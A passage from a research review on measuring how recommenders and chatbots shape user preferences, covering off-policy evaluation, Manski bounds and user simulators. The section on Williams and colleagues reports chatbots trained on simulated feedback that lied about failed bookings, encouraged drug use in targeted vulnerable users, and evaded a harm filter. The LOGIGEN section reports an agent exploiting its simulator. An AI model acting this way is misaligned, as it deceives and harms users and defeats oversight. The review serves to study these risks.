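These results show that the method can work when its assumptions are right or nearly right. Carroll and colleagues also tested a wrong choice model by giving the network an incorrect curve for how β varies around the circle. The network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics, though larger errors in the curve made the results worse. Wrong curves also predicted choices less well, so the researchers suggest using prediction error to find a better choice model. This only catches mistakes that worsen the predictions, so it can't help a company choose between models that predict the log equally well. Real people may also depart from the logit formula in ways that a different β curve would not capture.

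The simulated users were also unusually similar to one another. Their initial preferences clustered around 130° with a standard deviation of 20°, and they all changed according to the same rule. In the urn example, lasting differences between people look like changes within them. If people start out nearly alike, a large difference in their later choices is much more likely to reflect a change.

The log was more useful than most real ones, too. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random from a set of lists that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the full range of content 80% of the time and one of those lists otherwise. Neither rule depended on the user's earlier choices, so the log was close to a randomised experiment on exposure, whereas a real recommender shows football mainly to people who have already clicked on it. Carroll and colleagues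 also made the log resemble the random recommender that defines natural preferences, which is probably one reason the network predicted that recommender's average effect on 1,000 users well. The network was somewhat worse at estimating how particular users would have developed if they had seen random lists from the beginning.

They acknowledge most of this and say they can't guarantee that the results will carry over to real users, whose preferences may depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the content they expect. They add that learning such effects might take much more data, and more varied data. They also designed the simulation to give recommenders an incentive to manipulate users, which not every real system may have. In their model, "preferences" means whatever drives the choice of the moment, so someone who clicks on gossip every evening but would rather be reading novels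 counts as having a preference for gossip.

They hope that correct predictions of behaviour will give companies some confidence in the model's account of preferences. Predicting behaviour under the old recommender can't provide that confidence for the urn and fixed users, because both accounts predict every choice equally well. Predicting behaviour under a recommender that exposes people to different things would be a better test.

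### Estimates from real logs

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath review the literature in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025) and find that researchers have mostly assumed a rule for how preferences change and worked out its consequences. Many commercial-style recommenders learn from data how users' choices develop, which improves the recommendations but doesn't show how the recommendations affect preferences. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learns shifts in taste from real interactions. Its estimates change when a user's behaviour does, as with one user who abruptly lost interest in children's books, perhaps because their children had grown up. But as Lankireddy and colleagues point out, the paper is mainly about shifts with outside causes.

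*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) examines Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 for signs of the recommender's influence. It uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard it is for users to change their preferences, and finds that it rose significantly over the period. The analysis covers only users whose preferences changed according to the measure, so it leaves out anyone for whom the barrier was too high to overcome. The rise might also reflect changes in Amazon's customers or its stock of books. Rystrøm calls for measures that allow comparisons between commercial and non-commercial systems, which could help separate these explanations.

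Another approach compares what people watched with what the recommender would have shown them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) had one bot repeat a real user's viewing while another followed only YouTube's recommendations. It defines the user's preference as the difference in how partisan the two paths were. For extremely partisan users, the recommendations led to more moderate videos than the users chose for themselves. This is good evidence that the recommender was not pulling those users further towards the extremes at that point. But if earlier recommendations had helped to make them partisan, the method would count that partisanship as their own preference.

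The largest of these studies has the same limitation. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the viewing of two million Netflix users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The model uses the same formula to calculate every user's current tastes from what they have watched. To estimate the effect of recommending a title, the researchers assume that, after accounting for the information available to the recommender, the remaining variation in what it shows is as good as random. They checked this against an experiment that randomly changed how often people saw different categories of title. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

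That is strong support for the model's account of how recommendations affect what people choose to watch, but much weaker support for any claim about how viewing changes their tastes. When someone watches a thriller and the model raises its estimate of how much she likes thrillers, she may have acquired the taste or already had it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating these two possibilities. That is reasonable for predicting viewing, but it affects how we should read one of their main results. They compare people who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who don't, and attribute 51.3% of the difference in viewing to the first group's existing inclination to watch it, 41.9% to showing titles to people who respond especially strongly, and 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. If past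 recommendations shaped people's tastes, the 51.3% includes some of that effect.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, work out when a log can reveal a platform's influence without any experiment. Let x be what a user watches in a week and u what the platform recommends. They assume that

next x = f(x) + g(u) + shock

next u = h(next x) + r(u),

where the shocks are outside events, such as a World Cup, that are independent from week to week. The goal is to learn g, the effect of recommendations on viewing. The thermostat discussed earlier had no r term, since its heating depended only on the current temperature, and this made its effect impossible to separate from the room's own behaviour. A recommender with some memory avoids the problem. Suppose two users each watch four hours of football this week, but last week one watched none and the other eight.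 The recommender will now show more football to the second user, and the difference in what they watch next week reveals the effect of the extra recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive weeks are enough, if they can push viewing to any level and the platform responds to them sufficiently. A shock in only one week generally isn't.

The comparison assumes that last week's viewing is connected with next week's only through the recommendations. If the second user watched eight hours because she has always loved football, she will probably watch more next week whatever the platform recommends, and the method will count the effect of her taste as an effect of the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in x, such as the share of each user's clicks that goes to each category. This helps to the extent that those shares capture the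 user's lasting tastes. Even if the shares capture those tastes perfectly, g describes what people watch, and someone may watch more football because it is at the top of her screen without liking it any more than before.

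## Why do logs say so little about influence tactics that were never used?

In the football clip example, the log at least showed how often users clicked under the old system, but it was hard to explain those clicks and to predict what users would do once a click had different consequences. An influence tactic is a way of presenting, timing or wording things that changes what people do or want. When a new system uses a tactic that the old one never used, the company doesn't even know how often people respond to it.

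Suppose a subscription service has a chatbot for customers who want to cancel. It either reminds them of features they haven't tried or offers a discount, and 10% of customers stay after either message. The company is considering a new chatbot that would send one of these messages 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it would send a guilt message that nobody in the log ever received, telling customers that it will miss them and asking what it did wrong.

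Let x be a customer's circumstances, a the message and r the response. If the old chatbot chose messages by the policy π₀, the probability of the log is the product, over all its conversations, of

P(x) π₀(a|x) P(r|x,a).

No conversation in the log contains the guilt message, so the log is equally likely whether the message would keep every customer or none. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that such data contain no information about the rewards of actions the logging policy never chose.

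The missing condition is overlap, which means the logging policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy would take, in the same circumstances. In symbols, π₀(a|x) must be above zero wherever the new policy's π(a|x) is. For example, if the old chatbot offered discounts only to people who had been customers for more than a year, its log contains no responses to discounts from newer customers.

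Real logs have gaps of both kinds. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used data from Kuaishou, a video app that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one from a fixed pool. Over 17 days, 12,472 users saw 7,274 of these videos through random replacement, and about a quarter of those videos never appeared in the same users' ordinary recommendations. For videos in both logs, people watched an average of 34% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was chosen at random. The recommender also showed some videos more often than others, but most of the gap between the two logs' averages for each category came from differences in how much of the same video people watched. We would expect this if a recommender shows each video mainly to people who are likely to watch it.

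### Bounds for an unseen tactic

Let p be the share of customers who would stay after the guilt message. The new chatbot would then keep

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × p

of customers. Since p can be anything from 0% to 100%, the result can be anything from 8% to 28%. A longer log would determine the 10% more precisely, but the range would still be 20 points wide, because 20% of the new chatbot's messages are outside the log.

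*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) gives the general version. It splits the value of a new policy into a part from situations with overlap, which can be estimated from the log, and a part from situations without it. If all we know about the second part is the lowest and highest possible outcome, we can use those to calculate lower and upper bounds on the policy's value. These are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

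The bounds are tight when the new policy rarely departs from the old one. If the new chatbot sent the guilt message in only 1% of conversations, it would keep between 9.9% and 10.9% of customers. That range may be precise enough for a revenue forecast, but it doesn't help determine whether the message is manipulative, because p could still be anything from 0% to 100% among the people who receive it.

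### Why reweighting the log does not help

Estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation. A standard method is importance weighting, which counts a logged conversation more heavily if the new policy would have produced it more often. With n conversations, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

This works well when there is overlap. Suppose another chatbot sent reminders in 9,000 conversations, and 450 of those customers stayed. It offered discounts in another 1,000, and 200 stayed. Its replacement would reverse the proportions, so each reminder gets a weight of 1/9 and each discount a weight of 9. The weighted number of customers who stayed is 450/9 + 200 × 9 = 1,850 out of 10,000, or 18.5%. The replacement would achieve this rate if customers responded to each message as before.

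For the guilt message, π₀ is zero, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. That division never happens, because the log contains no conversations with the message. The sum leaves the message out and gives 8%, the bottom of the range. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward from the actions missing from the log. If the guilt message would really keep 60% of customers, the new chatbot would keep 20%, and the estimate would be 12 points too low however long the log was.

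Leaving actions out can also make a policy look better than it is. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, with 0 the best possible outcome. The estimate counts each untested action as a 0, so a policy with a true average of −0.7 can look as good as one with an average of −0.1 if it takes untested actions 60% of the time. An analyst who scored harm to customers this way would count every untested tactic as harmless.

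Some analysts divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of conversations. In the guilt message example, this gives 10%, which amounts to assuming that the guilt message works as well as the average logged message. The average weight is 0.8 when it should be 1, which shows that 20% of the new chatbot's behaviour is outside the log. Sachdeva and colleagues found that a particularly effective remedy was to consider only policies that rarely take untested actions. But this changes the policy under evaluation, and *DOLCE* (2025) points out that evaluating a changed policy is different from evaluating the original one.

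The main alternative to weighting is to fit a model to the logged responses and use it to predict the missing ones, as simulators do. The model will always produce an estimate for the guilt message, but Khan and colleagues call it a strong and unverifiable assumption that such predictions are accurate for cases the logs don't cover.

### Rare tactics and long conversations

A tactic that appears in the log only a few times is almost as hard to assess. Suppose the old chatbot sent the guilt message to ten randomly chosen customers and all ten cancelled. If the true probability that a customer stays after getting the message were 26%, ten cancellations in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper limit on that probability is therefore about 26%. It would take about 300 cancellations in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

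Still, ten trials narrow the range for the new chatbot from between 8% and 28% to between 8% and about 13%, which no number of extra conversations without the guilt message could do.

Sequences are harder to study from logs, because every step can be common while the whole sequence is rare. A new chatbot might ask whether a customer lives alone, compliment her, confide a made-up worry, ask for a small favour, and then propose a more expensive plan. If the old chatbot took each step in one session out of ten, independently of the others, all five would occur together in about ten of every million sessions. With seven such steps, a million sessions would probably not contain the sequence.

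Importance weighting is valid for the five-step sequence because there is overlap. But if the new chatbot always used the sequence, each of those ten sessions would have a weight of 100,000. One success among them would give an estimated success rate of 10%, and two would give 20%. The outcomes of the other 999,990 sessions would not affect the estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of methods based on importance weighting grows exponentially with the number of steps.

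### Why searching for the best tactic makes matters worse

Errors about untested tactics become more serious when a company uses a simulator to search for a better policy, because the tactics that look best are disproportionately ones the simulator overestimates.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict what percentage of customers each of 1,000 untested messages would keep, and the true figure is 10% for every message. The model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the company launches a message predicted to keep about 10 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 26% of customers, and it keeps 10%.

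| Messages compared | Average prediction for the best-looking one | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 23% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and its errors average zero across all messages. The forecast is too optimistic only because we pick the message with the highest prediction.

If some messages are truly better than others, part of the apparent advantage is real. Suppose the true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points around 10%. The best-looking of 1,000 messages would then have a predicted rate of about 33% and a true rate of about 21%, so the search would be worthwhile even though the forecast was too high. A statistician could correct the forecast if she knew how large the model's errors were. She can estimate them for logged messages by comparing predictions with responses that weren't used to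 fit the model, but untested messages have no responses.

Reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot improves by trial and error, can search through far more than 1,000 tactics. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents learned customer-service tasks with customers played by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The customers' replies varied less for one agent (temperature 0.1) than for the other (temperature 1). The agent with the more predictable customers got higher rewards in training, and its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout. But when another model, GPT-4.1, played the customers, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

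According to the researchers, this happened because the first agent had learned to exploit predictable phrasing, for example by prompting the simulated customers in ways that drew out extra hints. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists other simulator habits that an agent can exploit, such as agreeing with the agent's mistakes. Varying the simulated customers helped in the LOGIGEN experiment, but language models played all the customers, so we don't know how well either agent would do with people.

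### When the model misses a real weakness

A model can also underestimate a tactic's effect. Suppose the guilt message would keep 60% of lonely customers, many of whom would regret staying, but a model fitted to logs of reminders and discounts predicts 10%. If the company uses this model to simulate customers and tests the new chatbot on them, few will give in and the chatbot will look harmless. Training against this simulator would do little to teach a chatbot the tactic, but the chatbot might have learned it from the novels and messages in its original training text, or from the feedback of live users.

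The model that Carroll and colleagues fitted to their simulated users' log made an error of this kind. It estimated engagement with the most engaging recommender at 5.58, when the true value was 7.49. It also missed much of the harm. Judged by users' initial preferences, the value of their choices was −0.08, but the model estimated it at 1.28.

The second kind of error may also take longer to discover. If a company launches a manipulative tactic that its model underrated, sales are better than expected, and managers have less reason to investigate than if sales had disappointed.

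### Training on users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether chatbots would learn to manipulate susceptible simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. In most experiments, the same model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

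In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book flights, hotels or tickets, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. Honest reports of the error tended to get low ratings. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all. In another, users described problems such as gambling or drug use and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the behavior. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging it.

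Williams and colleagues then made most users in the second setting prefer responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others appropriately. It could identify the vulnerable users from their profiles, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot still learned to target the vulnerable users, who were the ones who liked red.

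These results are evidence about training more than about people. Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users' prompts rather than estimating it from anyone's log. The results show that if some users reward harmful replies and a chatbot can recognise those users, ordinary training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation. They don't show how many real users would reward such replies, or which tactics would work on them. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not to measure how common it would be. They did not experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

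Some of the findings are easier to apply to real people than others. A chatbot can benefit from lying about a booking if users like good news and can't check it right away, which is true of almost everyone. Encouraging drug use depends on a more specific weakness, but Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users with that weakness would be enough. This is reasonable, since 2% of a million users is 20,000 people. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

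If the simulated users had resisted manipulation, that would have been weak evidence that real users are safe, because the model simulating them might have given low ratings to tactics that work on people. When simulated users do give in, designers learn which tactics to look for, but they still need evidence from people to know whether those tactics work outside the simulation.

The experiment also showed that blocking a known tactic can lead a chatbot to learn another. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. General tests didn't reveal the targeting either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests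 of flattery and toxic language.

### How much new tactics resemble old ones

The range from 8% to 28% is based on the assumption that we can't learn anything about the guilt message from what we know about other messages. That assumption is arguably too cautious, because people's responses to different messages can be related and many new tactics are variations on old ones.

*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for actions that combine familiar features. One example is a film thumbnail that shows a man and a woman with a large title at the bottom, a combination that may be new even if each feature has appeared before. The simplest method the paper discusses requires that the logging policy sometimes used every feature in every kind of situation, and that the features' effects add together.

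For example, suppose a plain reminder keeps 10% of customers, a reminder with a discount keeps 15%, and a reminder with a deadline keeps 12%. If the two increases simply add together, a reminder with both will keep 17%. But a discount that expires in ten minutes might keep 40%, because customers have no time to compare it with other offers. Kishimoto and colleagues' own method allows for some such interactions, but the log must then cover more combinations of features. None of these methods can predict the effect of an appeal to guilt if the log contains no such appeals.

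A more general version of the optimist's case assumes smoothness, which means that similar tactics get similar responses. Let m(a) be the share of customers who stay after message a, and d(a,b) a measure of how different two messages are. The assumption is that

|m(a) − m(b)| ≤ L d(a,b),

where L limits how quickly responses can change. Suppose the guilt message is at a distance of 0.5 from the discount message, which keeps 10% of customers. If L is 0.2, the two rates can differ by at most 10 points, so the guilt message keeps between 0% and 20% of customers and the new chatbot between 8% and 12%. If L is 1, the range for the new chatbot is 8% to 20%.

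Khan and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to compare people instead of messages. Their method could use the responses of customers who received a discount to estimate how similar, newer customers would respond to one. It cannot estimate responses to a message that nobody received. For that, the company has to assume that similar messages get similar responses.

The log can show that L, the assumed limit on how quickly responses change from one case to another, is too small. It can't show that L is large enough, because responses may change faster outside the log. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a biological dataset that they had turned into a decision problem. With samples of 10,000, the fitted responses broke the limit every time at L = 1, about 89% of the time at L = 2, and never at L = 5. But a limit of 5 is so loose that we could learn nothing about one case from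 another that differed by 0.2 in a single trait, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Smoothness is easier to defend for some changes than for others. In Rawat and Rust's example, economists predict the effect of a car tax that Denmark has never tried. Buyers will experience the tax mainly as a different price, and they have dealt with prices all their lives. But influence tactics often work through small changes. A form with a box already ticked is almost identical to one with the box empty, but it may lead many more people to agree. For the assumption to be true, d would have to measure how differently people react to two designs, which is what the company is trying to find out.

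Knowledge from outside the log can help. A language model that simulates customers has been trained on a lot of text about guilt and flattery, so its predictions about the guilt message can draw on more than the company's log. Those predictions still need to be tested in experiments with people. Combining logs from many chatbots, as Carroll and colleagues hope to do with recommenders, also helps, because only one of the chatbots needs to have used a tactic in the relevant circumstances. But it can't help with tactics that a company forbids all its chatbots to use.

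## How well do simulators fitted to human data predict reactions to an unfamiliar assistant?

The most direct test is to give real and simulated people an assistant that is missing from the simulator's training data, then compare their reactions. In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues ran such a test on clothes shopping. They hired 897 people, who had 4,146 conversations with shopping assistants. They randomly assigned about 80% of the tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue using only part of each item's description.

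People rated each turn after finishing a task. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration was 0.06 and 0.16, respectively. They also accepted fewer of the bad assistant's recommendations, though that difference could be due to chance.

Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions for playing a shopper. Another looked up the three most similar human conversations at every turn and used them as examples. They fine-tuned the third, training it further on the human conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators had data only from conversations with the good assistant. When they talked to the bad assistant, they showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as the real shoppers had. Both came closer to the human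 pattern than the simulator with only instructions.

This is encouraging, but most people could have guessed that a confusing assistant would annoy its customers. Gemini's original training text must also contain many complaints about bad service, so we can't tell how much of the reaction came from the shopping data. Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of change. Reactions to an assistant that is repetitive, wordy or unusually formal might be harder to predict.

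The frustration scores in this comparison also came from a language model that read the conversations. Its ratings correlated weakly with the shoppers' own, at about 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration. Outside human raters did no better, and they agreed with the language model much more than either agreed with the shoppers. So the simulated shoppers sounded frustrated in the right circumstances, but it is much harder to tell from a conversation how real shoppers felt.

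The simulated conversations were still easy to tell from human ones. A classifier trained to do this gave them an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Much of the difference was in vocabulary, since a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A low human-likeness score can be misleading, because a simulator can use the wrong words and still accept or reject the right products. A high score can be misleading too, since a classifier trained on the first simulator's conversations recognised only about 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's as simulated.

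### Labels taken from the end of a conversation

Developers who want to test an assistant on a particular kind of customer, such as one who gets frustrated, often label each logged conversation by how it ended, as described earlier. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that this builds the old assistant's behaviour into the simulated customer. Someone labelled "easily frustrated" may have been a patient person who got a series of useless answers. A simulator given that label will produce angry replies even if the new assistant's answers are perfect. They call this look-ahead bias, because the simulated customer's early replies depend on information from the end of the logged conversation.

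In the earlier example of two products, half of the old agent's conversations were labeled "purchase". The simulator draws that label half the time, before the agent recommends anything, and the label determines whether the simulated customer buys.

| | Real customers buy | Simulated customers buy |
|---|---|---|
| After the better recommendation | 80% | 50% |
| After the worse recommendation | 20% | 50% |
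| With the old agent, which alternates | 50% | 50% |
| With a new agent that always makes the better one | 80% | 50% |

A developer who compared overall sales with the log would find a perfect match, because the two errors cancel out under the old agent.

The paper's first theorem gives the factor by which the simulator makes a conversation too common or too rare. The factor is the product of one ratio per turn, which is the label's probability before the agent acts divided by its probability afterward. A purchase after the better recommendation has a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it happens only 62.5% as often as it should. A refusal has a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so it happens 2.5 times as often as it should. If a conversation could have received several labels, the theorem averages over them. The new agent's policy does not appear in the formula because the error comes entirely from the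 old agent's data.

A second theorem is about how errors accumulate when the agent changes. For each simulated conversation, we can divide the true probability of the user's replies, given the label and the new agent, by the probability the simulator gives them. This ratio would always be 1 for a correct simulator. Otherwise it varies, and because each turn multiplies it by another factor, the variation compounds. If every turn's factor has a variance of at least η, the variance after T turns is at least

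(1 + η)ᵀ − 1.

With η = 0.1, this grows from about 0.6 after five turns to 1.6 after ten and 5.7 after twenty. A few simulated conversations then have to represent a large share of what real users would do, much as a few logged conversations did under importance weighting. A better text generator would not help, because the mismatch comes from the label.

Removing the label avoids the bias, but developers then cannot choose which kind of customer to simulate. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three alternatives. Developers can use only traits fixed before the conversation, such as the customer's goal. They can have the simulator update a description of the customer's state at every turn, using only the conversation so far. Or they can give the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so it can learn how customers' replies depend on the kind of assistant they face.

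They tested the last two on conversations about footwear between real people and thirteen assistants. They trained the simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them on the other four, which had different styles. The first two columns below are for an assistant designed to be extremely terse. The last column covers all four new assistants and shows how much the user's total word count varied, relative to real people, in conversations of six or more turns.

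| | Words per turn | Negative sentiment | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Label from the finished conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 7.19 |
| Same label, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 2.14 |
| State updated every turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 1.44 |
| Updated state, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 1.07 |

The last simulator very closely predicted people's reactions to assistants that were not in its training data. It had the advantage of being trained on nine other styles, the kind of varied data that Carroll and colleagues hoped would help with recommenders. But all the assistants were selling shoes, and it is easier to predict how much people write than what persuades them.

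The results were more mixed on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The simulator that updated its state at every turn averaged 4.8 turns per conversation, closer to real users' 4.3 than the 7.4 of a simulator given labels from finished conversations. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, and both simulators did so in only about 30%. The labelled simulator was closer to real users in the share of tasks left unresolved, with 83% against their 85%, while the updating simulator left 77% unresolved.

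### Customers who are too easy to help

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people on a wider range of tasks. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer normally played by a language model. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, then 31 simulators played them in the same tasks with the same agent.

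The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to provide all the details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of those from people and 1% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while polite messages made up 15% and 49% respectively. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

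Most of these simulators were general language models instructed to play a customer. The four fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like characters did no better, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2. The agent did worse with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. The researchers deliberately kept their new human conversations out of the simulators' training data, so the results do not show what fine-tuning on similar customer-service conversations would achieve.

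When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

If simulators inflate two agents' success rates equally, the inflation might not matter to a company that only wants to choose between them. The main experiment used a single agent, so it didn't test whether the inflation is equal. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and checking whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

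Simulated conversations can also look realistic individually but lack the variety of real users as a set. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave the users' goals to 24 simulators. A language model described how each real and simulated user behaved, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical, to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

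| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| humanlm-opinion, also fine-tuned | 0.247 | 0.531 |

A simulator's success in one setting is a poor guide to its success in another. Of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest divergence on coding and UserLM-8b the lowest on writing, though UserLM-8b's writing score may be too favourable because its training data overlapped with the test. The simulator humanlm-opinion was nearly tied for first on coding but had the lowest score of the four fine-tuned simulators on τ-bench.

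Part of the measured gap may also come from simulators correctly predicting how people would react to a different assistant. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a recent model, but the real conversations in WildChat were with other, mostly older assistants. Real people might also have behaved differently with Qwen3.5, perhaps by asking for fewer corrections, and the comparison would count a simulator that predicted this as wrong. The baseline of real users does not include such a change.

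Simulators have improved since then. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, whose conversations passed the paper's tests for both staying on task and sounding natural 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator. Real conversations were still 28.2% ahead of UserLM-2.0 on naturalness.

### Training assistants that people prefer

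The best evidence that fitted simulators are useful beyond their logs comes from using them to train assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulator used to train them. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat.

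Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the one trained with the role-playing simulator to the original only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Larger fine-tuned simulators also produced better assistants on a benchmark based on real conversations, but larger role-playing ones did not.

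WildChat's users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the small assistant was already unfamiliar, and it became more so as training changed its behaviour. The fine-tuned simulator was evidently realistic enough to produce improvements that real people noticed. But it could do this without accurately predicting their reactions, because real users often leave out information and make ambiguous requests, and an assistant can learn to handle this even if the simulator mispredicts when they do it.

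Separate language models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation, so the simulators did not decide what counted as a good one either. If the reward had been the simulated user's approval, as it was when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated feedback, errors in the simulator's reactions could have mattered much more. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly or starting simulated conversations from partly completed real ones.

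### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model generalises across psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a written description of the experiment and everything the person has done in it so far.

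Centaur was tested on people left out of its training data and on experiments it had not seen. One experiment replaced a spaceship story from the training data with a story about magic carpets. Another asked people to choose among three slot machines, when the training data had included games with two machines or more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, converted from the reported results.

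| | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted better than the alternatives in every row, strong evidence that fitting a model to human choices can improve its predictions in new situations. But each prediction was based on the same person's real behavior up to that point. A company simulating customers of a new assistant has no such history, so the simulator has to use its own earlier replies instead.

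This can make a large difference. Suppose someone chooses one of two slot machines 50 times, notices that the other has started paying better, and chooses that one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, but when it generates a sequence of choices on its own, it never switches machines.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur on its own in a task like this. It adapted only weakly after the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted more convincingly, although it had predicted individual choices less accurately. The paper judged this against a well-known learning model, not human data. On a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on, a specialised model was better at predicting people's choices and reproducing their pattern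 of errors.

The two groups disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better machine and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. So a simulator can match people on one summary of their behaviour without reproducing the pattern that an experiment was designed to measure.

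Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur uses the experiment's instructions. In the four tasks it predicted best, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur mostly did not follow the order, and still predicted people's recorded choices better than specialised models did. When given only the list of earlier choices, it outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers.

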